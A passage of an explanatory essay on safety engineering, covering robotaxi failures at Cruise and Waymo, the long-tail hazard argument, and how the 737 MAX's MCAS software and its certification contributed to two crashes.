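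People disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. Koopman uses Exponent's own data to reply that, almost five seconds before the impact, the paths the car predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider one. He adds that the car could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Both may be right, since a car can react quickly to something it did not predict. The dragging is much harder to defend, and Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have stopped to investigate.

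California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because the software could make a car pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

### School buses, 2025 and 2026

American drivers on most roads must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars slowed or stopped for these buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained why in a filing to the regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

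Waymo had designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had existed for some time without causing the problem. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

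The interaction of the two features created the hazard, but outsiders cannot tell whether either feature was faulty, because Waymo's filing describes the behaviour and not the specification. If the new prediction method failed to meet its specification, it had a fault of the kind ISO 26262 covers. If it met its specification but was not accurate enough around buses, the problem falls under ISO 21448.

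Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed software that prioritized waiting for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

Waymo cars still passed stopped school buses after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Federal investigators also began investigating another passing in Austin on 25 March, as Talk1370 reported in *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

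In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Koopman had already written in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully fix the problem. Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, although a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was inadequate.

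### Which hazards could engineers have found in advance?

ISO had not published any version of ISO 21448 when the Tempe crash happened, but engineers following its process would almost certainly have identified jaywalkers as a hazard. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during automated driving. The loss of tracking history was less obvious, because engineers would have had to consider classification and path prediction together. A track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle might have exposed it. Operator distraction was also foreseeable, because Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones in the 11 months to February 2018.

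Nobody was likely to predict the exact sequence in San Francisco. Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But engineers following ISO 21448 identify dangerous vehicle behaviour before they look for its causes, and moving off after a collision is plainly dangerous if someone may be under the car. An analyst could therefore have identified the risk of dragging in advance without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash.

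Waymo could have found its original school-bus problem by rerunning a wide range of bus scenarios with the August software. It's harder to say whether those tests would have included the circumstances in which the new predictions went wrong. Anyone can foresee that a remote assistant will sometimes give a wrong answer, as one did in the January incident, but a company learns mostly from operation how often this happens and with what kinds of question.

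These analyses are harder than they look in hindsight. Before a crash, the important scenario is one of many on a very long list, and someone has to decide which ones deserve attention. Koopman advises developers not to let their personal sense of what is reasonable override methodical safety engineering.

### The long tail

Koopman and other critics argue that rare dangerous situations may be so numerous and varied that a company can fix each one it meets and still see new ones at almost the same rate. Engineers call this the long tail. In his paper on Cruise, Koopman warns that cars without a human safety driver will have many opportunities to make disastrous decisions in situations their designers consider unforeseeable.

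Suppose two fleets each have 100 dangerous events per 100 million km. In fleet A, ten causes produce about ten events each. After 100 million km the engineers have seen all ten causes, and if they fix them the events stop. In fleet B there are 100,000 possible causes, each producing one event per 100 billion km on average. Over the same distance, the engineers see about 100 of these causes and fix them all. This removes only a thousandth of the causes, so they should still expect about 99.9 events in the next 100 million km.

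The companies could use their records to help tell which fleet they have. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a rule, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often causes not yet seen will produce events. The rule divides the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the distance driven. For fleet A this gives almost zero, because nearly every cause has appeared several times. For fleet B it gives about 100 events per 100 million km, which is correct.

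But the result depends on what counts as the same cause. Waymo's cars passed school buses in September because of a faulty inference about blocking traffic, and in January because a person answered a question wrongly. An engineer who counts mechanisms rather than situations would record two causes seen once each, instead of one cause seen twice, and would therefore expect more new causes to appear.

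The three cases give only limited support to the long-tail argument. It is rare for another vehicle to throw a woman into a car's path, but jaywalkers and school buses are ordinary. Fixing common problems can reduce harm a lot, and developers evidently still had some to fix. The argument becomes stronger as developers fix them, because a growing share of the remaining danger comes from situations nobody has seen.

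### Restricting, releasing and monitoring

Developers can reply that they don't have to anticipate every hazard. They can restrict where a car drives, release new software gradually, and watch for problems and fix them before many people are exposed.

A restricted operational design domain reduces the number of situations a car can encounter. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or snow. The fleet had already covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. These limits and repeated drives did not make the route safe, because people could still walk across the road. Roads inside the domain also change. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to Miller's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (2026).

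The school-bus case tests both gradual release and monitoring. Waymo deployed its August software broadly in mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September, so the smaller early stages had apparently not revealed the problem. Monitoring worked better, since it detected that first event without a police report or a crash. But it took another eight weeks for every car to get the repair. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025, so the fleet covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. A weakness in a software release affects every car that receives it, although a company can also repair them all within days once it knows what to change.

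The overall safety record is good, though limited. Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. That December, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that comparison is sound, the cars may have prevented many injuries, and critics should weigh it alongside the failures.

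Waymo's record is less informative about deaths. On American roads, roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/*T* rule, a fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could still have a true rate as high as three per 100 million. It would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than the average, which includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo's first 100 million miles also came before the August 2025 software, so they could not have revealed a problem that began with it.

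Crash statistics also omit dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. None of the school-bus passings in Waymo's recall filing involved a collision, so a count of injuries would not include them. Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, an estimated 42 million times a year according to a survey-based figure in Education Week (2026), and five other vehicles passed the bus in the January incident. A fair comparison would have to account for how many stopped buses human drivers and Waymo's vehicles each meet, and for ISO's 2019 rule against systematically unacceptable scenarios.

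On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A single injury does not refute a favourable average or settle whether the car drove cautiously enough for a street near a school.

### Searching for hazards automatically

A company can also look for rare situations before its customers encounter them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, from the University of York, describes a simulator-based system that uses two language models to direct the search. One proposes a layout of obstacles and goals based on the navigation software's requirements and a description of its surroundings. The other criticises the proposal, and the first revises it before the simulation runs.

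If a layout exposes a weakness, the system generates similar ones to find the cause. Otherwise it tries something different. Afterwards it groups the results to identify shared triggering conditions, which engineers can use as evidence in a safety case. In simulation, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods, and the whole system ran on a laptop. The paper also cites earlier work in which an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly alters and selects test scenarios, found obstacle-avoidance failures that manual and random tests often missed.

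Engineers can use these methods to uncover hundreds of weaknesses without waiting for hundreds of incidents, which partly answers the long-tail criticism. They still need traffic data to decide which weaknesses matter most, and a simulator in which remote assistants never make mistakes would not have produced the January school-bus incident.

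## How did MCAS turn one wrong sensor reading into two crashes?

Both 737 MAX crashes began with a broken sensor, whereas investigators found none in the automated-car crashes. In each 737 MAX crash, a vane on the left side of the nose gave a badly wrong reading. The MCAS software responded to it as its designers intended, and kept responding until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

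The fullest account of how Boeing developed MCAS is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2011 Boeing needed to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and decided it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up.

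The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. Boeing found that the 737 MAX's new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

Pilots could feel this through the control column. US rules require test pilots to fly a steep, tightening turn at a high angle of attack, and the column must resist their pull smoothly throughout. On the MAX, the resistance weakened partway through the turn. Boeing tried adding small metal fins to the wings, but that did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

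Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in manoeuvres that airline pilots hardly ever fly, although Euronews (2019) and other news outlets called it an anti-stall system. MCAS tilted the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the control column, which then felt as it should.

### The original logic

Indonesia's transport-safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) describes the software that both aircraft carried. It worked as follows:

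1. MCAS could act only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted. It became active when the measured angle of attack rose above a threshold, which varied with the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
2. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle and the speed, up to 2.5 degrees.
3. When the measured angle fell far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back to where it had started.
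4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Using the switches also reset MCAS.
5. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds after a pilot released the switch, MCAS gave another nose-down command.

Boeing's engineers assumed that a pilot who used the switches would bring the aircraft fully back into balance, so that a new command would start from a safe position. The software did not check whether the pilot had fully rebalanced the aircraft.

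MCAS did not check the angle of attack reading from one sensor against the other. The MAX has one vane on each side of the nose, and each of its two flight control computers read the vane on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight. The left computer ran it on the first flight after the aircraft powered up, and the two alternated from flight to flight after that. An aircraft with a faulty left vane could therefore have trouble with MCAS on one flight and none on the next.

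The same vane also supplied the stall warning and helped to correct the airspeed and altitude on that side's display. If it read too high, the captain's column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and his airspeed and altitude readings differed from the first officer's. The crew then faced several alarms before MCAS activated.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the electric trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling. The pilots could still cut power to the trim motor with two switches between the seats, then move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

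### Why pulling harder was not enough

The cockpit scale for the stabilizer runs from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17, with one unit per degree. At one point during the Lion Air crash flight, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the setting from 6.19 to 4.67, about 0.25 units a second. The captain then used his switch for eight seconds in total to bring it back to 6.27, or 0.2 units a second. At those rates, a pilot needs about five seconds to undo four seconds of MCAS.

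Suppose the stabilizer starts at 6 units and the pilot answers each full-sized MCAS command with a one-second tap on the switch. Each tap raises the setting by 0.2 units but allows MCAS to lower it by another 2.5. The first command lowers the setting to 3.5, and the tap raises it to 3.7. The second command lowers it to 1.2, and the tap raises it to 1.4. The third drives the stabilizer to its nose-down limit, less than 40 seconds after the trouble began.

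Pilots cannot keep offsetting repeated nose-down MCAS commands with the control column alone, because the column moves only the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer. Indonesia's accident investigator, KNKT, found that repeated MCAS commands could build up an imbalance too large for the elevators to counter, according to the aviation-analysis site AirInsight, which reproduced the finding. Boeing had assumed the elevators would be enough. In simulator tests for the Indonesian investigation, the column became "too heavy" to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did not counter.

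### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

MCAS was originally much weaker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the first version operated only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It also required both a high angle of attack and a high G-force, the extra load that people on board feel in a tight turn.

Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly close to a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, a year before certification, the programme's leaders approved a version of MCAS that also worked at those speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Lower speeds require a larger movement because the force on a tail surface falls with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the stabilizer must move about four times as far to have the same effect.

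KNKT's list of inputs to the version that Boeing delivered includes the angle of attack, speed, pitch rate, flap position and whether the aircraft was in the air, but not G-force. A false angle-of-attack reading alone would not have activated the first version during a normal climb after take-off, because that version also required a high G-force, which an airliner does not experience in such a climb.

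Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the KC-46 military tanker. It used at least two vanes, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power to push the nose down. A pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the column.

Some Boeing engineers noticed the weaknesses in the MAX version. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single vane. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

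That was at best true of faults the computers could detect, such as a broken wire. A vane that works electrically but points the wrong way produces a number that looks valid. Engineers and pilots discussed false readings again at a meeting on 22 June and decided that no redesign was necessary, because other systems would also react to the failure and MCAS was small in comparison. Two days earlier, an engineer had written that a pilot might fight MCAS and end up "in a large mistrim", but did not otherwise consider it a safety matter.

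### The flight that landed

On 26 October 2018, warning flags appeared in place of the speed and altitude on the captain's display of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Two days later, technicians in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Tests after the crash showed that the old sensor had a broken circuit that worked only above about 60°C. The aircraft had detected that fault and rejected the data. The replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high, but its signal appeared valid.

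On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's column began shaking at take-off and did not stop. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up. After this happened several times, the captain cut power to the trim motor. When he restored power, the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

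After landing, the pilots reported that the airspeeds and altitudes disagreed and that a warning light for the column-feel system had come on. They did not report the shaking column or their use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta flushed the air-pressure sensors, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that the equipment passed, and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m.

### Lion Air 610

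The aircraft took off again at about 6.20 a.m. on 29 October with 189 people on board. Its two vanes still differed by about 21 degrees, and the captain's column began shaking as the nose wheel left the runway. Two minutes later the flaps were up, and automatic trim moved the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them kept MCAS inactive for a while, but nobody on board had any reason to know this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

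Meanwhile the captain had asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which the first officer took more than a minute to find. By then the flaps were retracting again, and the cockpit recorder had picked up no discussion of them. MCAS activated as soon as the flaps were fully retracted.

For more than five minutes, each time MCAS pushed the nose down for a few seconds, the captain trimmed it up again, and the stabilizer setting stayed between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. He then asked the first officer to fly. KNKT's account of the handover does not record him explaining how much trimming it had taken to keep the nose up.

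The flight recorder preserved the last minute in detail. The pull is the force that the sensor on the first officer's column measured.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | Setting afterwards | Pull on the column | First officer's nose-up trim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | Not given | 1 second |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 65 lb | 5 seconds |
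| 27 | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb | 2 seconds |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb | 2 seconds |
| 1 | Still running at the end | Not given | Not given | None |

By the time the trim setting reached 0.3 units, MCAS had trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer had trimmed nose-up for only eight. He was pulling on the control column with 93 pounds of force (about 42 kg). Most of MCAS's commands came about five seconds after he released the trim switch, as Boeing had programmed. The aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute shortly before it hit the Java Sea.

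### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that had certified the MAX, told pilots to use the cutout switches if the stabilizer kept moving by itself. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 therefore had instructions that the Lion Air pilots did not have.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa, the reading from its left angle-of-attack vane jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees higher than the right vane's. No airliner climbs that steeply after takeoff. The captain's control column shook, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The crew tried to use the autopilot, which would have kept MCAS inactive, but could not keep it engaged, according to the accident summary *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* on the aviation-safety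 site SKYbrary.

The NTSB reports that after the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for nine seconds and the captain reversed only part of the movement. Five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS acted again. This time he reversed all of the new movement, but not what remained from the first. The crew then cut power to the trim motor as instructed. That stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still in a nose-down position and the crew could no longer correct it electrically.

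The pilots had to keep pulling back on their control columns. The engines were still at take-off power, and the trim wheel gets harder to turn by hand as an aircraft speeds up, because the air loads on its tail increase. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had turned the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

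### Where the investigators differ

KNKT says its reports are not meant to assign blame, and it attributed the Lion Air crash to many causes. It judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate, but also traced the false reading back through the sensor's maintenance. Xtra Aerospace, a Florida workshop, had miscalibrated the replacement vane unit when repairing it in 2017. An installation test in Denpasar should have revealed the error, but KNKT could not establish that the technicians had done the test properly.

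The engineers in Jakarta had little information to help them find the faulty part. Boeing's troubleshooting guide for disagreeing airspeeds listed the vane fifth among six possible culprits and included no step for measuring the angle it reported. An alert for disagreeing vanes would have pointed them to the vane. Boeing intended the alert to be standard on every MAX, but a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

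KNKT also found that the pilots did not effectively manage the alarms, the repeated MCAS commands and the radio calls, partly because the situation was difficult and partly because of weaknesses in flying by hand, following checklists and communicating. These weaknesses had already appeared in training, according to the contributing factors reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives.

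The NTSB focused on how Boeing had expected pilots to respond. It compared all three flights and found that the crews responded in different ways, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In its view, people inevitably make mistakes, and a good design limits the consequences.

Ethiopia's investigators published their final report in December 2022. They named MCAS's repeated nose-down commands, set off by the false reading, as the most probable cause, and attributed the reading to electrical problems that dated from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the cause, but it attributed the false reading to something striking the sensor's vane, most likely a bird. It also concluded that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, which had extracted the data from the recorders, also thought the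 Ethiopian report included too little about the crew. It believed that poor coordination between the pilots had contributed to the crash, especially before MCAS first acted.

The cause of the false reading matters to whoever makes or maintains vanes, but it does not excuse the design. Boeing had to expect false readings because vanes stick out from the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House Committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which vanes on US aircraft were damaged this way.

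The pilots who landed in Jakarta showed that a crew could survive the failure, but one crew's success is weak evidence that most crews would have. The Ethiopian crew might have survived too if they had reduced power and trimmed fully before using the cutout switches, but they had to work this out within minutes, with a false stall warning and conflicting instruments.

### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. FAA (2020) set out the faults Boeing had to correct and the proposed fix for each.

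| Original design | Repair |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one vane | The software uses both vanes to prevent a false reading from activating MCAS |
| MCAS could give a new command each time a pilot released the trim switch | MCAS acts once, and cannot act again until the measured angle has returned to a low value |
| Each command added to the last, wherever the stabilizer already was | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column |
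| A very rare computer failure could move the stabilizer, and only a prompt response from the pilots would prevent an accident | The two flight control computers monitor each other and shut down erroneous commands |
| The alert for disagreeing vanes worked only with an optional display | The alert works on every aircraft |

Comparing the two vanes' readings would have kept MCAS inactive on all three flights. Boeing set the maximum permitted difference at 5.5 degrees with the flaps up, and the actual differences were about 21 and 59 degrees. Limiting MCAS to one activation would probably also have saved Lion Air 610, since the captain had already reversed more than 20 commands. The limit on total movement leaves the pilots enough control even if MCAS activates when it should not.

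The monitoring between computers addresses a failure that played no part in either crash. Boeing and the FAA found the failure when they reviewed the whole stabilizer system. Until then, landing safely after it would have depended on how quickly the pilots reacted.

Boeing also revised eight emergency procedures and proposed new pilot training. The vane manufacturer added an independent calibration check after repairs, and airlines had to test both vanes on every MAX before it could fly passengers again.

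A crew with one bad vane can still face a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds, but MCAS will no longer push the nose down as well. With only two vanes, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which vane is right, so it turns MCAS off. Losing MCAS is acceptable because pilots hardly ever need it. Comparing the vanes would not help if both were wrong by a similar amount, for example if they froze in the same position, but the limits on repeated activation and total stabilizer movement would still protect the aircraft.

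## Why did certification pass MCAS, and what changed afterwards?

Boeing's engineers knew MCAS might push the nose down when it should not. They judged this a moderate problem because they expected pilots to recognise and correct it within seconds. The FAA accepted that judgement when it certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and much of what went wrong in certification followed from it.

### How a hazard's rank sets its safeguards

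In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the ways an aircraft function could fail and rank how bad each failure would be. That ranking determines how rare the failure must be, and therefore how much protection the designers must add.

| Rank | What the failure could do | Customary limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduce safety margins | Once in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Reduce control or redundancy, or give the crew more work | Once in 100,000 |
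| Hazardous | Seriously injure or kill a few people, or leave the crew barely able to cope | Once in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Kill many people, normally with the loss of the aircraft | Once in 1 billion |

FAA guidance adds that no single broken part should be able to cause a catastrophe.

According to the NTSB, Boeing ranked unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. Boeing then only had to show that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. One vane can be reliable enough to fail less than once in 100,000 hours, and the ranking did not require Boeing to use a second, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes. If Boeing had ranked the hazard as catastrophic, it would have had to compare the two vanes or limit what MCAS could do with a false reading.

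Boeing gave the failure a higher rank, "hazardous", in the steep turns and other unusual conditions for which it had first designed MCAS. The limit there was one failure in 10 million hours. But Boeing assumed that an aircraft has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in such conditions, and it multiplied that figure by the probability that the system would fail:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

A system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass this test, so the milder rank for normal flight set the stricter limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) objected to the calculation. The FAA had commissioned this review from experts at its own offices, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, led by former NTSB chairman Christopher Hart. The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating how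 reliable a system must be. The multiplication also assumes that the failure and the unusual conditions are independent, but a false MCAS command can itself push an aircraft out of normal flight.

### A simulator test without the alarms

Boeing asked pilots to assess the hazard in an engineering simulator. According to the NTSB, engineers made the stabilizer move at the same speed and for the same length of time as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier.

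The engineers did not simulate anything that might have caused the stabilizer movement, such as a faulty angle-of-attack vane, so the pilots in the simulator did not feel the control column shake or get warnings that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's stabilizer safety assessment did not include these effects either. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to see how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause.

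Ranking a failure by its effects is sensible because engineers then don't have to repeat the test for every wire or chip that could cause it. But the method works only if the cause has no other effect on the people who must respond. A faulty angle-of-attack vane did not meet that condition, because it gave the crew several other problems to think about before MCAS pushed the nose down.

After Boeing strengthened MCAS in March 2016, pilots evaluated it again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same rank. Boeing's engineering simulator also did not reproduce the forces that pilots would feel in flight when turning the trim wheel by hand, as members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review found when they used it in 2019. A crew practising in the simulator could not have learned how hard the wheel becomes to turn at high speed.

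### Four assumptions about pilots

Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions about pilots in these tests. The table compares those assumptions with what happened on the flight that landed in Jakarta and the two that crashed.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unintended movement and can counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure | All three crews trimmed against the first movement, but none immediately treated it as a runaway stabilizer |
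| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The first officer of Lion Air 610 could not hold the nose up while pulling with 93 pounds of force |
| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the column | Lion Air 610's captain did so repeatedly, but his first officer did not fully reverse the last commands, and the Ethiopian captain reversed only part of the first |
| Pilots follow the emergency procedure they have memorised | The crew that landed used the cutout switches after several activations, Lion Air 610's crew did not use them, and the Ethiopian crew used them while the aircraft was still badly out of trim |

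The crew that landed also had help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat. The House Committee credits him with recognising the problem and telling the other two what to do. An ordinary crew has two pilots, so the flight was even weaker evidence that pilots could be expected to cope.

Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a failure they already had a procedure for. But MCAS paused whenever a pilot trimmed, so each time he could reasonably think he had dealt with the problem.

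The procedure had a weakness too. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and then trim by hand, which did not work for the Ethiopian crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA check whether the procedure put enough emphasis on trimming electrically first.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The third came almost word for word from an FAA guide to flight testing, which stated that heavy control forces would not last for "any significant duration" because the pilot would trim them away.

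### Four seconds or ten

Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, with one second to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The full 2.5-degree command took a little over nine seconds, so it would finish before a pilot who took ten seconds responded.

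The figures came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should wait before correcting a failure. A test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's numbers and traced the three-second figure to the 1960s, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It cited FAA studies in which private pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study also found that airline pilots took much longer to react than the guidance assumed, even to events they expected.

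Boeing had its own evidence that some pilots might respond too slowly. On 1 November 2012 one of its engineers emailed two test pilots about a simulator session in which the stabilizer ran away during a steep, tightening turn. One pilot, working closely with a colleague, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The engineer asked whether training and knowledge of MCAS would make pilots quick enough, or whether Boeing should design for a catastrophic hazard because some pilots would be too slow.

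The House Committee found that Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA wrote, reviewed, approved or received these documents. Neither the committee nor Boeing could find a record that anyone had told the FAA about the result. The MAX's chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known about the result at the time. He had also not known that MCAS used one vane or that it could activate repeatedly.

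This session showed that the same failure could be hazardous or catastrophic depending on a few seconds' difference in how quickly the pilot responded. Boeing therefore had good reason to investigate further before relying on a quick response. The conditions differed from those of both crashes, since the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot cut its power and the aircraft was in a manoeuvre that airline pilots hardly ever fly. Two pilots are also too few to show how often a crew would be slow.

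### Nobody assessed MCAS as a whole

Boeing documented MCAS mostly by revising papers from the previous 737, so descriptions of its logic, inputs and connections were spread across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function. It accepted that a manufacturer could split an analysis between documents if they were well organised and followed the function from beginning to end.

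When Boeing's engineers analysed the vanes, for example, they looked at what they considered the worst case, in which one vane gives no data and the other gives wrong data. They had already ranked this case as catastrophic, so they did not update the analysis when they added MCAS. They never analysed the case in which one vane gives wrong data and the other works, which happened on all three flights.

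A worst case can matter less than a milder one that happens far more often. Suppose each vane fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both vanes will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. An aircraft could easily meet the limit for catastrophic failures when both vanes fail, yet still be dangerous when only one does, which is thousands of times more likely.

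Boeing analysed the safety of revision C of the MCAS requirements, which covered only high speeds, but the review found no documented safety analysis of the software after that revision. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical condition and that the low-speed version therefore needed no new assessment.

Boeing's pilots and engineers discussed repeated activation in June 2016 and concluded that it was no worse than a single activation. This conclusion depended on the same assumption about retrimming as the original ranking. Boeing later acknowledged in a presentation to the FAA that the reasoning was recorded in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

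The reviewers also had the impression that Boeing used hazard assessments to describe an existing design, when the assessments should have helped shape it. The engineers responsible for a system also assessed its safety, and the reviewers could not identify an independent group with that job. Boeing instructed its designers to remove a hazard or protect against it before relying on the crew, but with MCAS they relied on the crew first.

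### An unchanged part that mattered

The MAX was a modified version of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the changed-product rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must generally meet current standards for the parts it changes and the areas those changes affect. It may leave the rest under older standards, and it can ask for exceptions where new standards would be impractical or add little safety. The rule spares manufacturers from proving again that familiar parts work, and makes improvements cheaper to introduce.

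The rule did not cover unchanged parts that affected a change, and this gap mattered greatly for MCAS. The vanes affected MCAS, but they fell outside the review because Boeing had not changed them and adding MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that assessors also examine "areas affecting a change", which would have included the vanes.

The review found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not require manufacturers to analyse every interaction across the aircraft. It recommended that they start by assuming a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, and then show which parts it does not affect. The FAA had no criteria for when an old design can no longer accommodate modern safety improvements, so the review also recommended that it set some.

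Boeing had obtained some exceptions, including from parts of the newer standard for cockpit alerts, by arguing that differences from the previous 737 might confuse pilots. This argument applied only to pilots who had flown the older model. But Air Canada bought the MAX as its first 737, and the first officer of the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX.

### What the FAA knew

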